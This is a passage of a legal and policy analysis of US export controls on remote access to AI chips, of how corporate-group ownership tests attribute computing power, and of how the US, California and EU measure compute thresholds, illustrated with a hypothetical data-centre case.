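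BIS's authority is also stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. Requiring a licence to ship new chips to HostCo is conventional, since BIS has long restricted exports based on how the recipient will use them. Requiring HostCo to seek a licence when it takes on new Chinese customers depends on treating a rental as a change in the chips' end use or end user. That reading is plausible, but it fits poorly with the 2009 opinion that renting out capacity is not an export. BIS's authority is weakest for the 90-day deadline for existing services, because nobody has shipped anything new and the chips are being used as before.

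A company would find it harder than usual to test these arguments in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the federal statute under which companies normally challenge regulations. It could still argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or it could raise its objection as a defence against a penalty. Few cloud providers would want to break the rule to raise that defence, particularly if they depend on American chips.

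The rule's terms could still change without a lawsuit, because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Morrison Foerster give the deadline for comments as 19 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives 18 January, which is the sixtieth day but also a federal holiday. Both dates fall about a month before existing data centres must have their licences.

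The rule's unusual origin makes its future harder to predict. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although BIS will have to process the applications and enforce it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

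## Corporate groups, parent companies and ownership thresholds

The remote access rule treats SubCo, a Japanese company that rents chips under its own contracts, as a restricted customer because its parent, ParentCo, has its headquarters in China. Whether a customer is restricted therefore depends on its corporate group as well as on the customer itself. The broadest version of this approach attributes computing power used anywhere in a group to the whole group.

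The main argument for this view is that a group can easily rearrange itself. ParentCo could form another Japanese company for a small fee, move SubCo's engineers into it and sign a new rental contract. A finished model is a set of files, which SubCo could send to its parent within hours. ParentCo can also replace the directors of a company it owns, so SubCo's computing power is available to ParentCo even if it has never given SubCo an order. A test based on who directs the computing would attribute none of it to ParentCo until ParentCo gave such an order.

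The group view counts the computing a group uses, not the hardware it owns, so the processors that SpaceX rents to Anthropic would still count as Anthropic's. Under this view, SubCo's 600 chips count as ParentCo's, but LabCo's 300 do not, because LabCo is independent and so remains outside ParentCo's group.

### Where a group ends

Laws use three tests to decide which companies belong together.

| Test | What it asks | Main evidence | Where it applies |
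|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | Where is the company at the top of the chain headquartered? | Company registers, location of the head office | US controls on AI chips |
| Ownership share | Do restricted parties own at least a fixed percentage? | Shareholder registers | US Treasury sanctions |
| Actual control | Who can decide what the company does? | Voting rights, board appointments, conduct | California's SB 53, EU competition law |

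The first test is incomplete, because officials still have to decide what makes one company the parent of another. They need either an ownership percentage or a definition of control.

### The guidance of May 2026

For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 control on chips for restricted-country companies into a worldwide licensing system, which BIS then declined to enforce. Crowell & Moring describe the resulting confusion among exporters about whether the 2023 control was still in force.

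BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, states that exporters still need a licence to send advanced computing chips to a company that is headquartered in a restricted country or has an ultimate parent there, wherever the company itself is located. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers computers containing the chips. The remote access rule has since repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and restated the older licence requirement.

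A distributor therefore needs a licence to ship even one such chip to SubCo in Japan, unless a licence exception applies. The rules on renting are more lenient, because SubCo's 600 chips alone fall below the remote access threshold.

The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. It also set no ownership percentage for identifying an ultimate parent and did not specify whether control also counts.

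The same test can also help a company. The remote access rule introduced a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their supplier reports the shipments. WilmerHale says the supplier must report monthly. A Malaysian subsidiary of an American company can therefore receive chips without this licence, while a locally owned competitor cannot.

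### The 50 percent rules

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. OFAC (2014) adds separate holdings together, so two sanctioned owners with 25 percent each are enough. Sanctioned parties that control a company but own less than 50 percent of it do not trigger the rule.

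BIS adopted the same ownership threshold in September 2025 for companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Until then, restrictions on a listed company applied to its branches but not to separately incorporated subsidiaries, so BIS had to keep adding new subsidiaries to the list as companies set them up. The Affiliates Rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least half owned by listed companies.

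Exporters can be liable under the Affiliates Rule even if they did not know who owned their customer. If an exporter knows that a company on a restricted-party list owns shares in its customer but cannot find out how many, it must resolve the doubt or get a licence, unless an exception applies. A committee of officials can exclude particular affiliates from the rule.

BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year. Winston & Strawn's *The BIS 50 Percent Ownership Rule* (2025) puts the number of newly restricted companies in the many thousands. Both figures could be right if most sellers would rather drop an affected customer than apply for a licence.

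The rule was in force for six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, in return for China suspending its export controls on rare earth minerals, according to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule*. On 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the two countries' trade truce is due to end. The rule will return then unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises that the duty to investigate unclear ownership continues during the suspension.

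The suspension does not help SubCo buy AI chips, because the ultimate-parent test is a separate control that remains in force. The Affiliates Rule would matter to SubCo if ParentCo were on the Entity List, because many listings restrict a much wider range of products than AI chips.

### Adding up shareholdings

Suppose the Affiliates Rule is in force, and both ParentCo and a second Chinese company, AllyCo, are on the Entity List. They own shares in MidCo, a Singapore company, which owns half of VentureCo, a Japanese company that wants to buy servers. Unrelated investors own the remaining shares.

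| Company | Relevant owners | Total that counts | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MidCo | ParentCo 35%, AllyCo 15% | 50% | Yes |
| VentureCo | MidCo 50% | 50% | Yes |

These percentages match an example in the rule. Once MidCo is restricted, its whole 50 percent stake in VentureCo counts, even though ParentCo and AllyCo together have an economic interest of only 25 percent in VentureCo. That 25 percent comes from multiplying their half of MidCo by MidCo's half of VentureCo, and the rule does not multiply percentages down the chain.

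If AllyCo sold 1 percent of MidCo to an unrelated investor, the listed companies would own 49 percent. MidCo would no longer be restricted, so none of its stake in VentureCo would count. The two Chinese companies' economic interest in VentureCo would fall by only half a percentage point.

The method can exempt a company with more Chinese ownership than one it restricts. Winston & Strawn explain that BIS traces indirect ownership in the same way as OFAC. If ParentCo owned 49 percent of each of two holding companies, and these together owned all of VentureCo, neither holding company would be restricted. VentureCo would therefore not be restricted either, although ParentCo's economic interest in it would be 49 percent.

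### A 49 percent stake with control of the board

Suppose ParentCo owns 49 percent of SubCo and Japanese investors own 51 percent, but a shareholders' agreement lets ParentCo appoint four of SubCo's seven directors. ParentCo can choose SubCo's managers and approve its computing budget. SubCo is part of ParentCo's group under a control test but not under a 50 percent ownership test. The Affiliates Rule treats shared directors and large minority stakes only as warning signs that call for more investigation.

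ParentCo might not need the agreement. If thousands of small investors held the other 51 percent and only half of those shares were voted, ParentCo would cast about 66 percent of the votes. Accountants consider how widely the other shares are spread when they decide which companies to include in a group's accounts. A regulator could start from those accounts, but an exporter would find them harder to apply than a percentage threshold.

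OFAC's recent cases show that facts about control can matter even when no sanctioned person meets the ownership threshold. In June 2025 it imposed a penalty of almost $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that had managed an investment for the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* reports that GVA had a legal opinion clearing the investing company because no sanctioned person owned half of it. OFAC rejected the opinion because GVA's managers had dealt with Kerimov and his nephew personally and knew Kerimov still had an interest in the investment.

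After these cases, the 50 percent rule remained a test of ownership, not control. Sanctions cover any property in which a sanctioned person has an interest, so OFAC could act without deciding that Kerimov controlled a particular company. A chip control that depends on the customer's parent would need its own provision to achieve the same result.

OFAC's method of identifying sham transfers is easier to adopt. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026), which does not have the force of law, lists warning signs such as an unreasonable price, a buyer with close ties to the seller, a sale near the date of the sanctions and the seller's continued involvement. If ParentCo cut its stake in SubCo from 51 to 49 percent by selling shares to a former manager at a low price just before a new rule took effect, a regulator would have good reason to disregard the sale.

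### Akzo Nobel and Bestfoods

European and American courts start from opposite assumptions about whether a parent is responsible for its subsidiary. The European Commission fined the Dutch company Akzo Nobel and several subsidiaries €20.99 million for a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. Akzo Nobel argued that it had not determined its subsidiaries' market conduct.

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that can include several companies. If a parent owns all the shares in a subsidiary, the authorities may presume that it has decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct. The EU's Court of Justice upheld a parent's liability on this basis in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* in 2009. A parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary acts independently, but parents rarely succeed. In 2021 the Court applied the presumption to Goldman Sachs,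 which had held all the voting rights in a cable maker but not all the shares.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of parent companies in *United States v. Bestfoods* in 1998. The federal government wanted Bestfoods to help pay to clean up a polluted chemical plant in Michigan that one of its subsidiaries had run. The Court unanimously held that controlling a subsidiary does not make a parent liable as the operator of the subsidiary's plant.

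The parent is liable in two situations. The first is when a court "pierces the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separate company because its owner has misused it, for example to commit fraud. The second is when the parent ran the plant itself, by managing operations connected with the pollution. Directors who serve both companies are presumed to act for the subsidiary when they deal with its business. The Court sent the case back for more fact-finding, partly because a CPC employee with no post at the subsidiary had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

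If ParentCo owns all of SubCo, then under the *Akzo Nobel* approach ParentCo would be presumed to decide what SubCo computes unless ParentCo proved otherwise. Under *Bestfoods*, the government would have to prove that ParentCo took part in running the 600 chips. It could do so by showing that ParentCo's head of research, who had no post at SubCo, approved each training run. Showing only that a director of both companies had approved SubCo's annual budget would probably not be enough.

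The European presumption suits a rule meant to keep a capability from ParentCo, because the evidence about who directs SubCo may be in China, where American investigators cannot get it. The American test is fairer for deciding whether to punish ParentCo for one dangerous training run. Neither fits export controls exactly, because both cases were about holding a parent liable for its subsidiary's conduct, whereas the chip controls restrict a subsidiary because of its parent.

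In *Sumal* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a cartel victim could claim damages from a subsidiary for its parent's part in the cartel, but only if the two companies formed one economic unit and the subsidiary's business was linked to the cartel. A similar condition would restrict SubCo's AI research but not a ParentCo subsidiary that used computers only to run hotels.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

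In 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than individual models or uses. Their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggests that duties could begin when a company's spending on AI research and development passes a high threshold. Bank regulators similarly examine the whole institution, not just individual loans.

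They argue that the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming a poorer guide to risk, because developers also improve models after the main training run and by letting them compute for longer before answering. Some dangers also arise before a company releases anything, such as when it uses a powerful model internally or fails to protect its secrets from theft. A spending threshold would exempt small developers, but it could miss one that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

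Regulating the company reduces the need to attribute each training run, but an entity-based law still needs its own test for which affiliates count as part of the company. Without one, a developer could divide its research budget among several subsidiaries and keep each below the threshold.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer counts as "large", and has additional duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law defines affiliates by control, without setting an ownership percentage. They include companies that control the developer, companies it controls, and companies under the same control.

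Suppose a laboratory with $20 million in revenue trains a model above the law's computing threshold. It is not a large developer by itself, but it becomes one if its parent has $600 million in revenue. The parent does not become the model's developer. The group's revenue affects only how many duties the laboratory has, so the same computation is not attributed to every company in the group.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of capability. An independent laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few sales would not be a large developer under SB 53, but the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose could include it.

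### Cloud providers that own shares in AI companies

Some of the largest cloud providers own shares in AI companies that rent chips from them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, according to court documents reported by The New York Times. These percentages change with new funding rounds, but they illustrate how differently the three tests treat such investments.

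Neither Google's stake in Anthropic nor Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reached 50 percent, so an ownership test with that threshold would have kept the AI companies separate from their investors. A control test would have given the same result. Google had no voting rights or board seats at Anthropic. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest shareholder, but a nonprofit foundation with a slightly smaller stake, about 26 percent, controlled the company through its right to appoint the directors.

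Lowering the ownership threshold would create odd corporate groups. At 25 percent, the share used to identify beneficial owners in the 2024 know-your-customer proposal, OpenAI would have belonged to both Microsoft's group and the foundation's, and a regulator could have counted its computing twice. At 10 percent, Anthropic would have belonged to Google's group, although Google develops a competing model. Google would have been responsible for work that Anthropic ran on Amazon's machines, even though Google could not see or stop that work.

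A provider can still influence a developer by supplying its computing power. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under merger law and concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control the company. The authority considered, among other facts, that OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for computing power. If a developer could get chips from only one supplier, that supplier might control it in practice even if it owned very few shares.

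That sort of dependence is a good reason to examine the rental contract and any exclusive rights in it. But it is a weaker reason to treat the two companies as one user, because Microsoft's power to withhold chips from OpenAI did not give it the power to choose what OpenAI trained.

### Independent subsidiaries

The main objection to the group view is that it penalises subsidiaries that run their own affairs. Suppose ParentCo buys a Japanese maker of hospital scanners as an investment and lets its managers keep running it. Suppliers immediately need a licence to send the company an advanced AI chip, even though its engineers, products and customers have not changed. Its managers may have opposed the sale, and they cannot undo it.

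The reply is that the restriction addresses what ParentCo could do in the future. ParentCo could replace the managers within weeks and order the company to train a model for use in China. A regulator that waited for evidence of such an order might find it only after the model had left Japan.

That reply supports a presumption more than it supports an absolute rule. The law could let the subsidiary prove its independence through arrangements that its parent cannot reverse alone. The US government already accepts such arrangements from foreign-owned defence contractors. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner hands most of its voting rights to government-approved American citizens but keeps the economic benefits of ownership.

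ParentCo could similarly give its votes in the scanner company to Japanese trustees approved by the regulator. The scanner company would also have to keep its weights and training code away from ParentCo, since independent directors might still choose to sell ParentCo a model. These arrangements cost money and remove much of the reason for buying a company, so they would suit a large manufacturer better than a start-up with ten employees.

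The Affiliates Rule lets an affected company ask for an exclusion, and BIS expected about 35 such requests a year. The May 2026 guidance on AI chips includes no similar process. The scanner company's suppliers would have to apply for licences, however independent the company was.

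## How much computing power counts toward each party

A regulator that treats SubCo's chips as ParentCo's must still decide whether to count the 600 machines that SubCo may use or the calculations those machines perform. A company can exceed a legal threshold by one measure but not the other.

### Capacity and consumption

US export controls measure capacity, the computing power a party could use at a given moment, in total processing performance (TPP). California and the EU measure consumption, the computing a party has done over a period, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

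Suppose one customer runs 600 H100s for 30 hours and another runs 2,000 for 9 hours. Each uses 18,000 chip-hours and performs about 2.6 × 10^22 operations if the chips run at 40 percent of maximum speed. But the first has access to 9.5 million TPP and the second to 31.7 million, so only the second exceeds the remote access rule's threshold of 12 million. Treating them differently makes sense if the concern is how quickly a party could train a model, but not if it is how much training the party has done.

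According to the National Law Review, TPP comes from the manufacturer's performance claims, so it does not depend on how well the customer uses the chip. It also stays the same if a customer switches an H100 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, because the chip can then do twice as many operations at half the bit length.

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches to a format in which its chips perform twice as many operations per second could therefore reach a FLOP threshold in half the time without renting another chip.

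It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the TPP threshold. By the National Law Review's calculation, exceeding 12 million TPP takes 758 H100s, but only 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s. If ResellCo replaced SubCo's H100s with 600 B200s, SubCo's capacity would rise to 21.6 million TPP, though the number of chips in its contract could still be 600.

### The test case under each test

At 15,832 TPP per H100, ParentCo's side has access to the following capacity:

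| Chips | Calculation | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| SubCo's | 600 × 15,832 | 9,499,200 |
| LabCo's | 300 × 15,832 | 4,749,600 |
| Both | 900 × 15,832 | 14,248,800 |

SubCo alone is at 79 percent of the threshold. LabCo's chips bring the total above it because the rule also covers computing that a permitted customer does for a restricted-country company. HostCo would therefore need a licence, even though no single customer on ParentCo's side rents enough chips to require one.

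The next table shows how many of HostCo's 2,000 chips count toward each party under each test. It assumes that SubCo and LabCo are assigned specific chips and make their own technical decisions, that the unrelated customers share pooled capacity, and that ParentCo will own LabCo's model but not SubCo's.

| Test | HostCo | ResellCo | SubCo | LabCo | ParentCo | Unrelated customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
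| Hardware owner | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Account holder, HostCo's own contracts | 0 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Account holder, last contract in the chain | 0 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Control of named chips | 800 | 300 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Directing party | 0 | 0 | 600 | 300 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Beneficiary | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Corporate group | 0 | 0 | Counted under ParentCo | 300 | 600 | 1,100 |
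| Remote access rule | 0 | 0 | Counted under ParentCo | Counted under ParentCo | 900 | 1,100 |

SubCo or ParentCo reaches the 758 chips needed to exceed the threshold only in the last row. The remote access rule reaches that number by combining two tests. It counts SubCo's chips because of who owns SubCo, and LabCo's chips because of who receives the model. A law that used either test alone would leave ParentCo's side below 12 million TPP, unless it also counted SubCo's model as ParentCo's gain.

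When the restricted customers are unrelated, it is unclear whether the rule requires an operator to add their access together, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out. Suppose LabCo had no order from ParentCo, but HostCo rented 200 chips to a Chinese carmaker. Together, SubCo and the carmaker would have 800 chips, or 12,665,600 TPP.

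The rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, which supports adding together the chips that different companies rent. SubCo could then lose its chips because of an unrelated company's order. But if operators did not have to add the chips together, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies without a licence, which would defeat much of the rule's purpose. The case for adding SubCo's and LabCo's chips together is stronger, because both companies' access is attributable to ParentCo.

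The deadline for existing data centres applies to those providing a "significant volume of compute power". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule doesn't define this phrase, and WilmerHale think BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP.

### Forty-five percent of capacity or 62 percent of use

ParentCo's side has 900 of HostCo's 2,000 chips, or 45 percent. This is below the 50 percent threshold in BIS's older control on "primary" remote users.

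The 45 percent is a share of capacity, which can differ from the share of use. If ParentCo's side runs its 900 chips around the clock and the other customers run their 1,100 only half the time, an average of 1,450 chips are busy. ParentCo's side is then using 62 percent of the busy chips.

BIS's wording could refer to a share of capacity or a share of use. Holland & Knight quote it as referring to "total compute", which could mean computing done, but also to the remote user of a data centre's "computing capacity". A share of capacity is the more workable reading. If BIS counted use, ParentCo's side would pass 50 percent whenever the other customers ran their chips less than about 82 percent of the time, so HostCo could break the law because unrelated customers used their chips less.

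### A training run at two clouds

For consumption, the European Commission gives a formula based on the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieve on average.

Suppose a developer trains one model on 20,000 H100s at each of two clouds for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the training achieves 40 percent of it. At each cloud, the calculation is:

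20,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer's total is twice that, about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Each cloud's share is below the threshold.

| Threshold | One cloud's share passes it | The developer's total passes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | Day 15 | Day 8 |
| 10^26 (California) | Not within 90 days | Day 74 |

California and the EU place their duties on the developer, so a developer that splits its work between two clouds is still covered. Splitting would matter under a law that required each cloud to report customers that passed 10^26 operations, because the developer would stay below that threshold on each cloud. If that law used the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, the developer would have to spread the work over 13 clouds to avoid being reported.

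A capacity threshold would apply from the first day. The 20,000 chips at each cloud total about 317 million TPP, more than 26 times the limit in the remote access rule. If the developer were a restricted-country company, each cloud would need a licence regardless of what the other was doing. A small user like SubCo could more easily avoid the TPP threshold by splitting its work between unconnected providers.

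The FLOP thresholds apply to each model, so a regulator also has to know whether the developer trained one model or several. If the developer trained a separate model at each of the two clouds, neither model would pass 10^26, even though the developer would have used the same chips for the same time as it would to train one model across both. If the developer later merged the weights of the two models into one, the European Commission would count both training runs toward the merged model.

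The same distinction matters for ParentCo. Running for a year at 40 percent of maximum speed, SubCo's chips perform about 7.5 × 10^24 operations and LabCo's about 3.7 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and to include later development by its provider or on the provider's behalf. If SubCo started a model for ParentCo and LabCo continued its training, all of the work would count toward that one model, whereas if they trained two separate models, neither would reach the threshold.

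A FLOP total is only as accurate as the estimate of U. If the two-cloud training run achieved 32 percent of maximum speed instead of 40, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25, just under California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, if a developer reported 1.23 × 10^26, the actual total could be anywhere from 8.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, which is above or below the California threshold.

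The Commission's other method estimates computing from the size of the model and the amount of training data. For some large language models, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A regulator with only one cloud's records could use this figure to work out that half the computing was missing. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula would overstate the computing used to train them unless the regulator counted only the weights in use.

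### What the EU adds to a model's total

A provider whose model exceeds the EU threshold can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold as technology develops. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

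Providers must estimate the total computing power before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission reasons that developers plan such runs in advance and reserve chips for them. A reservation is therefore evidence of how much computing power a developer expects to use.

The cumulative total covers more than the main run:

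| Providers should count | Providers may leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training any existing weights that the model incorporates | Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one |
| Other computing that contributes to the model's capabilities | Research that helps only through lessons people learn from it |

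Synthetic data is training data generated by another model. The computing power used to generate it can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose LabCo trains a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Some of those tokens came from SubCo, which used a model of the same size to generate 25 trillion tokens, of which LabCo kept the best tenth. At two operations per weight for each token, SubCo performed 5 × 10^24 operations.

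The Commission's method counts all 25 trillion tokens, because SubCo had to generate them all to find the best ones. LabCo's total computing power is therefore 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. Counting only the tokens LabCo kept would give 6.5 × 10^24. If SubCo had published the data, LabCo could leave out the computing power used to generate it and report 6 × 10^24, even though the model would be just as capable.

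The Commission excludes public data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from the rest of the internet. That reason is weak when the developer generated the data itself or ordered it from an affiliate. Excluding only public data from unrelated parties would remove the incentive to publish data just before training.

### Fine-tuning and modified models

Developers often continue training a finished model on new data, which is called fine-tuning. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, SB 53 adds that computing to the original total, along with any used for reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations for the main training run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards would cross California's threshold of 10^26 during the later training.

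When one company modifies another's model, lawmakers have to decide whether any of the original computing power counts toward the company that modified it. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model for a few hours should not be a frontier developer under SB 53, even if the original training took 10^26 operations, because the law's definition depends on how much computing power that person used or intends to use.

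Under the European Commission's approach, a company that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more computing. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too.

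The US AI Diffusion Rule, now repealed, used a 25 percent threshold to limit what data centres could do, whereas the European proportion determines who takes on a developer's duties. BIS had planned to let approved data-centre companies import chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, the companies would have needed permission to train the most advanced closed models outside a group of allied countries, or for customers headquartered outside it. They could still have fine-tuned such a model without permission if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train it.

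Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed a lower figure for the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, which was still in force when they did the work. They found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 percent once fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent of the original computation, so they wanted fine-tuning to count once it exceeded 15 percent.

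For an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, these limits are:

| Rule or proposal | Limit on fine-tuning | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 4 × 10^25 | The company modifying the model becomes a provider |
| AI Diffusion Rule (repealed) | 3 × 10^25 | The approved data-centre company would have needed permission |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.8 × 10^25 | The fine-tuning counts toward the reporting threshold |

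SB 53 has no minimum percentage for modifications by the original developer, though they must be material.

The European test depends on the total computing power used to train the original model, which the company modifying it may not know. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that total, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. For the model in the table, the limit would fall from 4 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. SubCo's 600 chips could reach the lower limit in a little over five months, but would need more than five years to reach the higher one. The original developer can therefore subject its customers to a much lower limit by keeping the total secret.

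### Distillation and longer answers

Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and can give the smaller model abilities that would otherwise take much more computing. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can reduce the computing needed by a factor of up to about ten. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations might then match one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25, but its provider would report a total below the EU threshold. The European Commission excludes the larger model's training from that total, although the computing used to generate its private outputs would still seem to count, because those outputs are synthetic data.

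Counting the larger model's training in full would be too broad. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a large model and distilled it into 20 small ones, each small model would be above the threshold, however limited it was. Pistillo and Villalobos instead want regulators to allow for a compute saving of up to ten times. This comes closer to measuring capability, but if distillation saved only a factor of two, the model's compute would be overcounted by a factor of five. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. Testing the distilled model directly would be more reliable than applying a multiplier to its FLOP count.

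Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer than is most efficient can usually replace about 99 percent of the training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26, but it would be much more expensive to run. Training thresholds don't count this extra computation, so Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting computation after training too.

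A combined total would be hard to apply before release because a developer can't know in advance how much computation its customers will use. Capacity thresholds avoid this problem. SubCo's 600 chips have the same TPP whether they are used to train a model or to answer questions, and a large user needs many chips for either.

### Reservations and double counting

Cloud customers increasingly reserve capacity long before they use it. DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims* reports that Amazon's cloud division has also sold a good part of its 2028 capacity. A FLOP count excludes this reserved capacity until the chips are running. The remote access rule may cover it earlier, because the rule applies to a data centre that "is providing or will provide" access above the threshold. If HostCo had contracted to give SubCo 800 H100s in 2028, a supplier that knew about the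 contract would probably need a licence to ship the chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly limit on small orders applied to shipments, so it restricted how fast a company's computing capacity could grow but did not cap the total. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP per recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. At that rate, a company could have built up about 5,100 H100s in three years.

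Counting chips by access can also give a total larger than the number that exist. Suppose SubCo reserves 600 chips but leaves them idle half the time, and ResellCo lets a university use all 600 during those hours. SubCo and the university each have access to 600 chips, for a total of 1,200, but each uses an average of 300. A survey of national computing power should count the chips only once.

A chain of contracts can cause the same chips to be counted more than once. If HostCo reports the 2,000 chips it owns, ResellCo reports the 1,200 it reserves from HostCo, and SubCo and LabCo report the 900 they together use, a government that adds up the reports will count 4,100 chips instead of 2,000. It can avoid this by having each company state its role and then adding up the chips reported by companies in only one role, such as owners.

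BIS counted computing power by ownership in its programme for approved data-centre companies. A company's total was the combined TPP of the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A company headquartered in an allied country could place no more than 7 percent of that total in any single country outside the allied group. Counting by ownership suited a rule about where companies install chips, but it would have counted the processors that Anthropic rents from SpaceX toward SpaceX's total.

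Counting the same chips toward two parties is harmless when each has a separate duty. HostCo can be responsible for guarding SubCo's 600 chips while SubCo is responsible for what it trains on them. Double counting causes errors when officials divide a quota among companies, calculate a percentage or publish a national total.

FLOP totals can overlap too. If LabCo used SubCo's synthetic data to train three models, the 5 × 10^24 operations spent generating the data would seem to count in full toward each. That is reasonable for estimating how capable each model might be, because all three benefited from the data. But adding the three totals together would count those operations three times, making the sum 10^25 operations too high.

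### The records each count needs

| What the law counts | Main record | Who has it in the test case |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | Inventory of chips by type and location | HostCo |
| Reserved capacity | Contracts showing chips, dates and any subletting | HostCo and ResellCo |
| Capacity in use | Metered chip-hours for each customer | HostCo and ResellCo |
| FLOP for one model | Chip-hours, chip speed and utilisation for each training job | SubCo or LabCo |
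| A model's cumulative FLOP | Training history across all clouds, including synthetic data and earlier weights | The developer, with help from its suppliers |
| Computing for another party | Orders, payments and terms for delivering the weights | LabCo and ParentCo |

An inventory needs regular updates, and BIS's programme would have required approved companies to report every six months on the chips they had bought, moved and installed, including losses, damage and resales. The monthly reports now required for chips sent to American-owned companies in the five countries at high risk of smuggling cover less. According to the National Law Review, they include each product's TPP, the quantity and the parties to the transaction. They record deliveries, so officials could not use them alone to calculate how much computing power SubCo could access through a cloud.

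The European Commission wants the provider to report FLOP to two significant digits and describe how it estimated the figure. The provider also has to document its assumptions and the uncertainty. An invoice for 600 chips over 30 days shows 432,000 chip-hours, but not whether SubCo used them to train one model, test another or generate data for LabCo.

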